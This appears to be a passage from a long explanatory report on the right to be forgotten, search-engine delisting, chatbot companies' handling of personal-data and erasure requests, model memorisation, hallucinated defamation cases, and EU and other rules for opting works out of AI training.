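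The majority's best answer is that delisting would have left gaps. G. would have had to ask every search engine, and Le Soir's own search function could still have found him, since the regulators' 2014 guidelines generally exempt a newspaper's internal search from delisting. G. and the Belgian government told the European Court of Human Rights that the named version was accessible in late 2021, even after the order, although the newspaper's lawyer said the name was gone.

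Commentators disagreed about the result. Ni Chinneide (2023), in *Hurbain v Belgium*, considered it a fair balance. In *European Court of Human Rights issues judgment in Hurbain v Belgium*, Media Defence, a press freedom group that had intervened in the case, described it as an expansion of the right to be forgotten. Both views are plausible, since the outcome can be fair to G. and still set a worrying precedent for archives. The effect on archives will depend largely on whether national courts treat G.'s circumstances as exceptional.

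### What people ask for and what they get

Between May 2014 and February 2025, Google received 1,728,375 requests to delist 6,809,234 web addresses. It decided on about 5.9 million of these addresses and delisted 51.3% of them. The undecided addresses were still pending or lacked information. Annual requests rose from about 119,000 in 2019 to about 177,000 in 2024, or nearly 500 a day.

The delisting rate does not show that Google favors privacy and public access about equally often, because Google also refuses requests when the address is broken, when the same person has already asked about the page, or when the requester could take the page down themselves. Not all the pages are of public interest, either. The site with the most delisted pages is mrkoll.se, a Swedish directory of private individuals. Google granted about three quarters of the requests concerning it, compared with about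 a third for YouTube.

Private individuals have made 90.7% of delisting requests since 2016. Minors account for about 4%, and politicians and government officials for less than 2%. Search Engine Land reported earlier data in which the top 1,000 requesters made 14.6% of requests and obtained 20.8% of delistings. Most of these requesters were law firms and reputation management agencies, which may have been acting for many ordinary clients.

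*Five years of the right to be forgotten* (Bertram et al., 2019), a study by Google's own researchers, analysed nearly 3.2 million web addresses that people had asked Google to delist in the right's first five years. Many people wanted their personal details removed from directories and social media, while others wanted to hide their legal history on news and government sites. Lind belongs to the second group, where the public has a stronger interest in the outcome. Only Google could have produced data this detailed, but outsiders cannot tell from the totals whether it decided individual cases well.

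Most other organisations have far less practice with erasure requests than search engines do. In 2025, thirty-two European authorities examined how companies and public bodies handle erasure, and 764 organisations answered their questionnaire. The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) reports that most of them had received no requests in the previous two years. Seventeen authorities found organisations whose procedures for such requests were missing, incomplete or outdated, which makes arbitrary decisions more likely. Some organisations misapplied the exceptions in Article 17(3), while others struggled to delete data from backups or used anonymisation that did not work.

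Nearly two thirds of the authorities judged compliance "average". Authorities that carried out formal enforcement found refusals justified overall, which is somewhat reassuring. But some of the 7,943 organisations contacted did not reply, and some of those may have had no procedure to describe, so practice across Europe could well be worse than the survey suggests.

### Should a company be the judge?

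The main criticism of Google Spain is that it makes a private company decide, case by case, what the public can easily find. Newspapers called the ruling censorship. Google decides on Lind's conviction in private after hearing Lind's account and looking at the page, whereas a court would also hear the other side and publish its reasons. In the years after the ruling, 80 academics published a letter calling for more data on what search engines were removing.

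It is unclear how much of the judging people do. Google's public record of requests describes a manual review of each one, but its FAQ describes an automated system that sorts requests and can decide straightforward ones. According to the FAQ, Google's staff and outside contractors handle others, and senior staff and lawyers take the difficult cases. Automation is probably harmless for a dead link or an outdated address, but for an old conviction it would matter a great deal which requests the system classifies as straightforward.

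Defenders reply that Google makes only the first decision. If it refuses, the person can complain to a data protection authority, which applies its own criteria, or go to court. Courts could hardly hear 177,000 cases a year, and most requesters could not afford a lawsuit over a search result. Search engines also decided what people would find long before 2014, because they rank the results, and defenders argue that the ruling only made them accountable for one part of that power.

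This reply works well for requesters but does much less for the public. If Google refuses Lind's request, Lind knows and can appeal. A prospective investor who searches for Lind's name and finds nothing does not know that a link is missing, and so will not appeal. Website owners can ask Google to reconsider if they learn of a delisting, but they want readers, which is not quite the same as wanting to warn investors. An error in favour of removal is therefore less likely to be discovered than an error in favour of access.

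### Why delisting is a middle course

Delisting makes these errors less serious because it destroys nothing. If Google delists the newspaper's report of Lind's trial, the page remains on the newspaper's website and in Google's index. A search for the fraud scheme or the court can still bring it up, and the victim can still send people the link. Google can also reverse its decision if Lind later goes into finance or runs for office. None of this would be possible if the report were erased. If it stayed in the results, people who searched for Lind's name would keep finding the conviction for the rest of Lind's life.

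After delisting, people who already know about the fraud can still find the report easily, but an investor who knows only Lind's name probably won't. Delisting is therefore least harmful to the historian and most harmful to someone who needs a warning, which is why the regulators give so much weight to the public role of the person named and to whether the information concerns their work.

The balance between removal and access also depends on how a search engine is built. Google can remove a page from the results for a person's name while the page itself stays online. OpenAI has adopted similar criteria for personal information in ChatGPT, but a chatbot answering from its weights has no list of results from which to drop a page.

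## How do chatbot companies handle requests about personal data?

To ask OpenAI to remove personal data, Lind would fill in a form on its online Privacy Portal. A representative who can document their authority could also do this for Lind. The request would have to include the details that appear in ChatGPT's answers, links to the chats where they appeared, precise reasons for removing them, a contact email and proof of identity, such as a government ID.

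The link requirement is awkward for someone who doesn't use ChatGPT. Lind has to ask the chatbot about the conviction or find somebody who already has. A request to Google needs only a page's address, which anyone can look up. ChatGPT composes a new answer each time, so a link proves only that it gave that answer once. The identity check is easier to defend, because without it anyone could try to have a rival's details removed.

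### Nine factors

OpenAI lists nine factors it may consider when handling requests about personal data. They largely follow the criteria that European regulators wrote for search engines. No factor is decisive, but one important factor can outweigh several others.

| Factor | What OpenAI considers | How it might apply to Lind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Role in public life | Whether the information relates to a public or professional role | Favours removal, unless Lind handles other people's money |
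| Accuracy | Whether it is wrong, misleading or lacks context | Favours keeping, because the conviction is real |
| Ongoing relevance | Whether it still reflects the person's situation | Favours removal after 17 years without another offence |
| Sensitivity | Whether it concerns matters such as health or religion | Little effect |
| Public interest | Whether it helps users judge someone's conduct or services | Favours keeping if Lind sells investments |
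| Impact | Harm to private life, safety or opportunities | Favours removal if employers turn Lind away |
| Official sources | Whether it comes from a public authority or register | Favours keeping, though not for ever |
| Convictions and misconduct | Outcome, accuracy, age and remaining public interest | Could go either way |
| Children | Whether the person was a child at the time | No effect if Lind was an adult |

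Several factors overlap. For example, the age of a conviction matters under both "relevance" and "convictions", so counting how many factors favour each side would be a mistake. OpenAI doesn't say how much weight each factor carries or publish decided cases, whereas Google's anonymised decisions at least show outsiders how it treated a Belgian sex offender or a Bulgarian politician.

When someone disputes the accuracy of a statement, OpenAI relies on what the requester sends and says that it "cannot independently investigate disputed facts". It does accept that a court decision or another authoritative source can settle the matter, which helps people who have one. Search engines do not have to look for facts themselves either, but a rule that is fair to them is much less fair when applied to ChatGPT. Google lists pages that other people wrote, so someone who disputes a page can usually take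 it up with the publisher. When ChatGPT invents a statement, there is no publisher to approach, and OpenAI runs the system that produced it.

OpenAI also describes no step at which the victim or the newspaper could object. Lind supplies all the evidence and has no reason to mention a new job in finance, although OpenAI may ask for more information. If OpenAI refuses, Lind can complain to a data protection authority.

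### What approval changes

If OpenAI approves a request, the information should stop appearing in ChatGPT's responses. In one respect this goes further than delisting, which affects only searches for the person's name, because OpenAI mentions no such limit. If it applies an approval to every question, a user who asks about the scheme would get an account without Lind's name, which would protect Lind better than delisting but leave the victim worse off.

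When OpenAI approves a request, it does not promise to change the model's weights. Its procedure is for ChatGPT, but other businesses also build products on the same models.

There is little public evidence of how often OpenAI agrees. OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) gives worldwide totals for 2024. The company received 751,976 deletion requests and completed 98.3% of them at least in part. It also received 76,626 correction requests and completed 98.6%. These rates are not comparable with Google's 51.3% because they cover requests from users. OpenAI's example of a reason for denial is that it could not verify the account, which suggests that most people were asking about their own accounts. OpenAI does not report separately on requests like Lind's.

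### What other companies offer

Google lets people in places with suitable privacy laws object to its use of their personal data in its Gemini chatbot, or ask it to correct inaccurate data in Gemini's responses. They can use a form in Google's help centre or choose "Report legal issue" under the response itself. OpenAI, by contrast, told noyb that it could not correct a wrong date of birth. Google does not explain on its Gemini privacy page how it would make a correction last.

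Anthropic accepts requests about personal data in its training material and in Claude's responses. It asks for a name, an email address and as much detail as possible, such as a screenshot, the prompt or the web addresses involved. It warns that it has limited ability to find what it holds on any one person because it does not link training data to individuals. It may refuse when the public has an interest in the information, but unlike OpenAI, it does not list factors for that decision. Lind would therefore find it harder to prepare a good request to Anthropic or argue that a refusal was wrong.

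In 2023 Meta opened a form for people worried about personal information in its AI's responses, and it also asked them for the prompt and a screenshot. All four companies thus leave much of the work of finding the problem to the person affected. This is understandable, since a model has no index of the people it can describe, but people who never learn what a chatbot's responses include about them will not submit a request.

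### The names ChatGPT would not write

The best-known case of a chatbot company suppressing names involves Brian Hood. In 2005 he was chief financial officer of Note Printing Australia, a subsidiary of the country's central bank, and discovered that the company was bribing foreign officials. He reported it, and the Supreme Court of Victoria later commended his courage, according to Wilding's *Test case tanks*. ChatGPT falsely described him as one of the criminals and said he had spent 30 months in jail. Hood, by then mayor of Hepburn Shire, near Melbourne, learned of the error from members of the public, according to Reuters' *Australian mayor readies world's first defamation lawsuit over ChatGPT content* (2023).

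Hood gives his account in The Courier's *Hepburn Shire mayor Brian Hood drops lawsuit against tech giant*. He found it difficult even to work out whom to write to. OpenAI ignored his lawyers' first letter, and after several reminders it pointed to a small disclaimer on its website about ChatGPT's accuracy. Meanwhile, Hood took the story to the press. OpenAI then corrected the newer version of ChatGPT and made the older one return an error message when users asked about his past. Hood dropped the lawsuit in 2024, mainly because of the cost and partly because the changes had reduced the damages he could expect.

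In late 2024, users found that the name "David Mayer" made ChatGPT stop partway through an answer, delete what it had written and display an error. They soon had a list of six such names. Commentators offered many explanations, but only some are based on evidence.

| Name | What is known | What people guessed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brian Hood | ChatGPT falsely described him as a criminal, and he threatened to sue | OpenAI blocked his name to prevent more false claims |
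| Jonathan Turley | ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment claim against him; he says he never sued and OpenAI never contacted him | OpenAI feared a lawsuit |
| Guido Scorza | The Italian data protection expert had written about using the GDPR to delete ChatGPT's data on him | OpenAI met his erasure request by blocking his name |
| Jonathan Zittrain | The Harvard professor says he did not ask for a block | His writing about AI had something to do with it |
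| David Faber | He shares his name with a CNBC news anchor | Someone had made an erasure request |
| David Mayer | OpenAI says a tool flagged the name by mistake | A historian or a Rothschild heir had asked for it |

OpenAI first said only that ChatGPT sometimes withholds information about people to protect their privacy. It later added that one of its tools had mistakenly flagged "David Mayer", according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024). The heir David Mayer de Rothschild denied asking for a block. OpenAI soon unblocked "David Mayer", but the other five names still produced errors, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*. OpenAI therefore explained only one of the six blocks, and because it called that one a mistake, the tool was probably supposed to flag some of the other names.

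The user Marcel Samyn found that the model could write "David Mayer" through OpenAI's API, which software developers use to connect to it. The Express Tribune's *Bizarre ChatGPT bug prevents its from mentioning the word ‘David Mayer’* reports his conclusion that the fault lay in a layer OpenAI had added to ChatGPT, not in the model. This is good evidence of a name filter and a reason to doubt that a block in ChatGPT extends to other companies' products.

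Why OpenAI listed each name is less certain. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* treats the reasons as speculation, but Ars Technica reporter Benj Edwards replied in a comment there that the cause was known. He said the filter dated from April 2023, after a defamation settlement with Hood, and was meant to stop ChatGPT from making up claims about people. He added that OpenAI had not disputed this. The timing fits, since a Techdirt reader noticed the block on Hood's name about a month after he threatened to sue. But Hood says he dropped the case because of its cost and mentions no settlement, and OpenAI's silence doesn't confirm Edwards's account. Edwards is probably right about Hood and perhaps Turley, but his theory doesn't explain why Zittrain is on the list.

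### Blocking a name blocks everyone who has it

One David Mayer, a theatre historian in Manchester, had already been confused with a Chechen rebel on a terrorist watch list who had once used the name as an alias. The New York Times' *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?* reports that, according to his family, the mix-up disrupted his travel, bank transactions and academic correspondence until he died in 2023, aged 94. Nobody has established that OpenAI's tool flagged the name because of him. If it did, other David Mayers were briefly affected, though less seriously, because they shared his name.

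*Could the right to erasure in data protection law break AI?*, by the information law writer Jon Baines, explains why such a block goes beyond what the law requires. Baines shares his name with the owner of a travel company and an ocean specialist, so the words "Jon Baines" on their own do not identify him and are not his personal data. If he had them suppressed, the travel company could disappear from a chatbot's answers. The dentist Mara Lind would be in the same position, with no notice of the request and no obvious way to appeal.

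The person a block is meant to protect may not want it. Turley told The New York Times that it was chilling for academics to be falsely named and "then effectively erased". Hood's complaint had led OpenAI to correct the story about him, but by December 2024 ChatGPT could not write his name, so users could not get the correct version from it.

A more precise filter would look for a combination such as "Mara Lind" and "fraud". It would not interrupt most conversations about the dentist, though it could still cut off an answer about dental insurance fraud. A filter that could distinguish the two Linds would be better still, but it would need identifying details about both people, including the one who made no request.

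### Do the weights contain personal data?

OpenAI's filter kept a name out of ChatGPT's responses but did not change the model's weights. Whether such a filter satisfies a right to erasure depends partly on whether the weights contain personal data. European regulators have disagreed about this, as Staufer explains.

In a July 2024 discussion paper, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that language models do not store personal data. On this view, the weights reflect only how tokens (words or parts of words) tend to follow one another, and no single weight holds the statement that Lind committed fraud. The Danish authority took a similar view.

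The European Data Protection Board was more cautious in its Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024. It concluded that models trained on personal data "cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous". A company has to assess, for each model, whether anyone could extract personal data by means they are reasonably likely to use.

On Hamburg's view, Lind could use data protection law against the training documents and ChatGPT's answers, but the weights would contain no personal data to erase, so a filter could be a complete response. On the Board's view, if users can extract the conviction from a model, the model contains Lind's personal data, and a filter hides the data without deleting it. Lind would not automatically win, because the exceptions for free expression and other purposes would still apply. But a regulator could order a company to address the model itself or, in a serious case of unlawful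 training, to delete it.

Hamburg's argument about tokens is weak as a general test. A compressed file has no readable sentences, but it still contains the document if a program can restore it. The Board is right to ask what people can extract from a model. Hamburg's practical concern is stronger, because an order to erase one fact from billions of weights is of little use if nobody can do so cleanly.

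In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a set of changes to EU digital law called the Digital Omnibus. One change covers especially sensitive data, such as information about health or religion, that remains in training data or a model despite a developer's precautions. The developer would have to remove the data on finding it. If removal took disproportionate effort, the developer could instead suppress the data by keeping it from producing outputs or reaching other people. This change would not decide Lind's case, because the GDPR has a separate rule for criminal convictions. The Commission also proposed a narrower definition of personal data, under which the same information could be personal data for one organisation but not for another that cannot identify the person. The proposals need the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states, which can rewrite them.

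### Measuring what a model associates with a name

The Board's test requires someone to find out what a model can reveal about a particular person. Staufer built a dataset called WikiMem to make such checks possible. It covers 243 kinds of fact that Wikidata records about people, including occupation, blood type and "convicted of", and has 5,650 sentence templates for expressing them.

To test whether a model connects Lind with fraud, a researcher would give it the sentence "Mara Lind was convicted of fraud" and 100 versions with other offences. For each, the researcher measures the model's surprise, which is low when the model rates the words as likely. (The technical name is negative log-likelihood.) The score for each offence is then:

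score = [surprise after "this person" − surprise after "Mara Lind"] − [surprise after "this person" − average surprise after similar names]

The first bracket corrects for offences that the model rates as likely for anyone. The second corrects for offences it rates as likely for people whose names merely look like Lind's, such as "Aram Lind". In the form Staufer used, the terms for "this person" cancel out, so the score is how much less surprising the offence is after Lind's name than after the similar names. If the surprise value for "fraud" is 4 after "Mara Lind" and averages 6.5 after similar names, the score is 2.5. The fact counts as retained if no false offence scores higher.

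Staufer's experiment tested 15 models, ranging from 410 million to 70 billion weights, on five common facts, not convictions, each phrased in 11 ways. The smallest model, Pythia-410M, retained 4.4% of the facts about lesser-known people. The 70B version of Llama 3.1 retained 18.7%, less than the much smaller 8B version. Bigger models tended to favor the true answer by a wider margin, so size seems to affect a model's confidence more than the number of facts it retains. Mistral-Small, with 24 billion weights, retained none of the five facts for 46 of the 100 lesser-known people. Staufer suggests that its developer may have filtered the training data or removed duplicates. If so, preparing the data carefully could protect people before anyone has to make a request.

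These percentages count a fact only when the model retains it consistently across phrasings. The lenient count, which needs only one success, fits the Board's test better because an employer or a journalist could easily rephrase a question a few times. A company that wanted to show its model held no personal data would prefer the strict count.

The method measures what a model associates with a name, so both Mara Linds would get the same score for fraud. WikiMem can add facts to the sentence, such as occupation and birthplace, to make clear who is meant. When Staufer did this, every model's retention rate fell, perhaps because the added facts made more continuations plausible. A high score would therefore give Lind grounds for a request, but OpenAI would still have to work out which Lind the model was describing, if either.

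### Statements that nobody wrote

WikiMem looks for facts listed in Wikidata, so it would not have detected ChatGPT's false claim that Arve Hjalmar Holmen had committed murders. noyb filed a complaint for him in Norway, based on the GDPR's accuracy principle, which requires organisations to keep personal data accurate. It asked the regulator to fine OpenAI and order it to delete the false output and adjust the model. The complaint is now before the Irish regulator.

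Lawyers were still debating in 2026 whether an invented statement like the one about Holmen is personal data. There is a reasonable argument that it isn't. OpenAI had no record that called Holmen a murderer. The model produced a likely-sounding series of words after his name and might have produced a different story the next day, so there may be no stored statement to correct.

The argument that false information can be personal data is stronger, at least for the answer that a user sees. The GDPR gives people a right to have inaccurate data corrected, which would make little sense if the law didn't cover false information. Europe's regulators said in 2007 that information can be personal data even if it is untrue or unproven. ChatGPT's murder story also named Holmen and included his real home town, so a neighbour could easily have taken it to be about him. But this does not mean that the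 story is stored in the model's weights. An answer can be personal data once the model has written it, even if the model held no such story beforehand. In that case, the sensible remedy is to prevent the model from repeating the story, since there is no stored claim to erase.

If the accuracy principle applies to every sentence a chatbot writes about a real person, no developer can fully comply, and a cautious one might refuse to discuss private individuals. That would protect Holmen, but it would harm a dentist who wants patients to find the practice.

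Defamation law is the main alternative, but it has not helped people much so far. The journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit about firearms, and after several failed attempts it produced a false allegation that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia and lost in May 2025. He had not shown that Riehl believed the allegation, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025). Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, considers the case worth revisiting, partly because the court left some questions unresolved. In Australia, Wilding notes, Hood would have struggled to prove that enough people saw the false claim to justify substantial damages.

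A request under the GDPR costs little, and the person making it does not have to find a reader who believed the false statement. If the GDPR did not cover invented statements, someone in Holmen's position might have to wait until one had done real damage and then pay for a trial.

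## Can artists and publishers take their work out of AI training?

Artists and publishers usually rely on copyright, not data protection law, and many want to act before developers train a model on their work. In the European Union, developers may use a work unless its owner opts out. Owners who opt out in the right format can probably keep their own websites out of future models from companies that cooperate. Copies on other people's websites are much harder to keep out, and opting out does not remove work from models that already exist.

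### From a signal to a model

Suppose the newspaper that reported Mara Lind's trial does not want companies to train chatbots on its articles. It first signals this, usually in robots.txt, a text file listing the pages on a website that crawlers may visit. A crawler then has to read and obey the file. Whoever assembles the training dataset has to leave out the articles, including copies from other sources. Finally, the developer has to train a new model on that dataset. If any of these steps fails, the articles can end up in the model, and the newspaper has no easy way to find out.

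Until recently, publishers needed a separate entry in robots.txt for each company's crawler. On October 30, 2026, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each promised to honour one shared entry, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*. Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, wrote the specification, *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, and gives this example:

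```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

The first line names a purpose, where such entries normally name a crawler. The other two lines opt everything on the site except the press kit out of training. Microsoft will honour the entry from February 1, 2027, and Google plans to follow in early 2027. OpenAI aims to do so "in the coming months" and calls the effort voluntary. Anthropic has started work on it, and Meta has made no commitment.

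Publishers have to add the new entry even if they already block crawlers. Sasson (2026) explains in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* that no existing rule, even a general one addressed to all crawlers, counts as a shared training preference. Microsoft is retiring an older opt-out, so sites that rely on it will lose their protection on March 1, 2027 unless they switch.

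The effect of the entry varies by company. At Google, it also keeps a site out of Gemini answers that cite web pages, though not out of ordinary search results. A newspaper therefore cannot use it to opt out of Google's AI training and still get links from Gemini. Microsoft lets publishers state the two preferences separately.

Kelley submitted the draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, but the IETF has not endorsed it. The IETF's own working group on AI preferences had been designing a new type of line for robots.txt, such as "Content-Usage: train-ai=n", which would forbid training (Search Engine Land). That work has gone slowly; by late 2025 the group's draft vocabulary defined only two terms, and its members were not close to agreeing on either, according to one of its editors in Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2*. The companies'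 shared entry avoids this delay, but the companies chose the terms. In *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*, Abu-Fadel (2026) quotes Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition of publishers, calling this "the antithesis" of how standards should develop.

### Signals for websites and registries for works

An illustrator can use robots.txt only on a website they control. *Have I Been Trained?*, which the company Spawning launched in 2022, instead lets artists exclude individual pictures. They search LAION-5B, an image collection used to train several image generators, and mark the pictures they want to exclude. Spawning adds these to a list that developers can check before training. Stability AI agreed to use the list for Stable Diffusion 3. By March 2023, Spawning had recorded more than 80 million exclusions, mostly through partnerships with art platforms.

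| Problem | Signal on a website | Registry of works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copies posted by other people | The other website's owner decides | Can work if the developer recognises the copy |
| Models already trained | No effect | No effect |
| Several owners who disagree | Whoever runs the website decides | Someone has to choose between their entries |
| False claims of ownership | Rare, because only the site's operator can edit the file | A serious risk without identity checks |

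Copies are the biggest problem for visual artists. *Alliance members write joint letter to the Australian Government* (Creators' Rights Alliance, 2026) points to the almost six billion images in LAION-5B and argues that artists cannot find and opt out every copy of their work, including licensed copies and those on social media. A registry helps only partly, because if it identifies a picture by its web address, it misses copies reposted elsewhere. Recognising the picture itself would solve this, but cropping and editing can make a match uncertain.

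Registries also need a way to verify who is entitled to object. In December 2022, Benj Edwards of Ars Technica found that he could exclude pictures on Spawning's site without proving that he owned them. A false exclusion does less damage than a false deletion because the picture stays online, but it could still override the wishes of an artist who wants to be included.

Even honest owners of the same work can disagree. A picture book may have a writer, an illustrator and a publisher, but only the publisher can edit the robots.txt file on its website. If the publisher wants to sell the book for training, the illustrator has nowhere to record an objection. A registry could record both wishes, but it would need a rule for choosing between them. The EU's copyright directive refers to works that "their rightsholders" have reserved, but it has no rule for owners who disagree. The safest rule for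 a developer would be to leave out the whole book if anyone with a share in it objects, because the others could hardly license the objector's part.

Erasing one artist's style from an image model that already exists is a difficult technical problem of its own.

### The EU's opt-out law

Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive allows anyone to copy works they can lawfully access for "text and data mining", which it defines as automated analysis that generates information such as patterns and trends. Under Article 4(3), this permission does not apply if owners have expressly reserved their rights "in an appropriate manner", such as by "machine-readable means" for material online. Article 3 has a separate exception for scientific research, with no opt-out.

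The EU's AI Act also requires companies that offer general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations. A voluntary code of practice gives the details. Companies that sign it commit to following robots.txt, other protocols from standards organisations, and any further methods that stakeholders generally agree on at EU level.

The European Commission has spent 2026 trying to identify those further methods. It consulted stakeholders until January and plans to publish a list, which it will review at least every two years, according to CADE's *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols under the AI Act*. Stakeholders discussed seven methods at a meeting in June but disagreed, and the Commission postponed the next meeting.

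*Copyright & AI* (2026), an article from the Disruptive Competition Project, sets out the technology industry's objections and argues that none of the seven is fit for purpose. It is particularly critical of labels embedded in images and other files, because people can alter them, websites routinely strip them out, and they do not reliably show who owns the work. These weaknesses are real, but robots.txt, the industry's preferred tool, does not stay with a picture copied to another website either, so relying on it alone would leave an illustrator's reposted work unprotected.

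The lack of an agreed method also gives developers an excuse for ignoring opt-outs. Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026), from the organisation behind the well-known free licences, criticises both the lack of an agreed standard and developers' failure to respect the tools that exist. It proposes an EU registry of opt-outs. Euronews' *EU Parliament votes for ‘permanent’ fix for AI copyright* (2026) reports that the European Parliament voted in March 2026 for new rules to protect creative works from AI training, and the Commission is consulting on a possible new copyright law. Seven years after the directive, there is no official list of ways for owners to use their legal right to opt out.

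### What the courts have decided

The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, the German non-profit that made LAION-5B, after finding one of his pictures in its data. LAION had downloaded the picture from a stock photo agency to check whether the caption matched. The agency's terms of use, written in ordinary English, prohibited automated downloading. Kneschke lost in 2024 and again in December 2025, when the Higher Regional Court in Hamburg held that a reservation of rights must be in a form that software can act on.

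Wolters Kluwer notes that the ruling has limits, because the court judged the reservation by the technology available when LAION downloaded the picture. LAION had argued that software must be able to find a restriction, understand it and classify it without error. That argument was strong in 2021 but is much weaker now that language models can read a page of legal terms in seconds, so another court could reasonably decide that the same sentence is a valid opt-out for a crawler today.

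GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, showed in *GEMA v OpenAI* that ChatGPT could reproduce the lyrics of nine well-known songs in response to simple prompts. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court held that OpenAI's trained models contained copies of the lyrics and that the data mining exception did not cover them. The court reasoned that the exception allows copying to analyse a work, and that memorising it goes beyond analysis. It also held OpenAI responsible for the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers, rejecting the company's argument that the users who wrote the prompts were responsible. The judgment was open to appeal.

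If the Munich court is right, an owner who never opted out can still object when a model memorises their work. Other lawyers doubt that models contain copies. Bonadio (2026) argues in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* that training encodes statistical patterns and does not fix an author's expression. This seems right for most of what a model learns, but it poorly describes a model that can reproduce a song.

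The High Court in London decided the same month that Stability AI's image model was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs, because it did not store them. The two courts applied different laws to different kinds of model, and the evidence of memorisation was much stronger for the lyrics in the Munich case.

*Like Company v Google* is the first case about generative AI to reach the CJEU. Like Company runs Hungarian websites, one of which reported that a singer hoped to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. A user asked Google's Gemini to summarise the article. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, Gemini's answer described a 25-metre pool and local critics' worries, neither of which was in the article.

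Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court, gave his view on November 3, 2026. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) summarises it. Szpunar considers the questions about training hypothetical, because nobody has shown that Google trained on Like Company's articles. He adds that the data mining exception generally permits training. In his view, a chatbot that fetches an article to answer a question can infringe the publisher's rights in two situations:

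- The chatbot got around a paywall or another effective technical barrier.
- Its answer reuses the article's way of expressing the news so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original.

Anyone may still repeat facts. On this view, Lind's newspaper could stop a chatbot from closely imitating its trial report but could not use its press rights to stop the chatbot from mentioning the conviction. That is good for the fraud victim, but Lind cannot count on the newspaper's rights for help.

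Rijo reports that Szpunar thought the dolphin answer probably did not infringe, but rejected Google's argument that publishers implicitly permit reuse by putting articles online for free. The judges have not yet ruled and do not have to follow Szpunar.

Opt-outs have a weaker legal basis in the United States, where the main question is whether training counts as "fair use", which requires no permission. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated books was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per book, and to destroy the pirated files, but it did not have to remove the books' influence from its models.

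### Britain and Australia

Neither Britain nor Australia has adopted an opt-out law. In December 2024 the British government proposed a copyright exception for AI training that would let rights holders opt out, and called it its preferred choice. Only about 3% of people who answered the online questionnaire supported it, while 88% wanted developers to need a licence in every case. Creators' organisations had encouraged their members to reply, so these figures measure the strength of organised opposition better than they measure public opinion. The government has since dropped the proposal. British law still allows data mining without permission only for non-commercial research.

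Australia has moved in the other direction. Its attorney-general ruled out a data mining exception in October 2025, but a year later the government was considering an opt-out system for commercial developers. All 23 members of the Creators' Rights Alliance, a British body, signed a letter opposing it.

Australian law matters to British artists because copyright law generally depends on where the copying takes place, not where the work comes from. A permissive rule in Australia could let a company copy British illustrations and train a model on computers there, then offer the model to users in Britain. This would weaken the protection that Britain gives its own artists.

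### Do owners opt out, and do crawlers listen?

The best early evidence of how widely websites opt out comes from *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), which audited 14,000 websites that supplied text for three widely used training datasets and compared old and new versions of each site's rules. By 2024, robots.txt files fully restricted about 5% of the text in C4, one of these datasets. Among C4's most important and actively maintained sources, the share was at least 28%, and most of the increase had come within a year. Terms of use, which are written in ordinary sentences, restricted 45% of C4. If such wording counts as a valid opt-out, as Kneschke argued, it covers far more text than the robots.txt restrictions do.

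Those sources matter to people outside publishing. If the best newspapers withdraw their work and gossip sites do not, a future model's information about Lind may come mainly from the gossip sites.

Individual artists have found it harder to opt out. In *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2025), Liu, Luo and colleagues surveyed 203 professional artists. Most wanted a tool like robots.txt, but many had never heard of robots.txt itself. Others could not use it because the platforms where they showed their work did not let them edit the file. The absence of an opt-out is therefore weak evidence that an artist agrees to training.

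Crawlers comply unevenly with robots.txt. In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), Kim, Bock and colleagues changed the rules on their own institution's websites and watched how crawlers reacted. Over 40 days they observed 130 bots that identified themselves and many that did not. Bots were less likely to obey stricter rules, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file. One institution's websites may not be typical, but the researchers controlled the rules, which makes this better evidence than an ordinary traffic count.

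TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI companies for access, reported that the share of AI bots' page visits that ignored robots.txt rose from 3.3% in the last quarter of 2024 to about 13% in the second quarter of 2025. The increase is large enough to take seriously, although TollBit benefits if publishers are worried about crawlers, and many of these visits fetch a page to answer a user's question rather than for training.

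A more recent count reveals little about whether AI companies' crawlers obey robots.txt. ScalePost, another firm that tracks AI traffic, counted roughly a billion requests over 30 days from crawlers run by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI on more than 50 publishers' sites. Abu-Fadel reports that only 0.15% of these requests were for robots.txt. A low share doesn't show that crawlers ignored the file, because a crawler can read it once and then visit thousands of pages. On those figures, the four companies' crawlers requested the file about 1.5 million times, or an average of up to 1,000 times per site per day. They could have made that many requests whether they fully obeyed the file or read it and ignored it.

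A work can still end up in training data when a developer's crawler obeys an opt-out, because developers have other sources. Anthropic says its crawler respects robots.txt, but the company also trains on datasets that it buys or that others have made openly available. Paul Bannister of Raptive, a company that works with online publishers, called the new shared entry "window dressing" because the companies have not promised to avoid data from third-party scrapers or from Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. To exclude these works, a developer would have to check every dataset, including those collected by others, against current opt-outs before training. Outsiders cannot currently verify whether any company does this.

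### A missing tool and a rule about style

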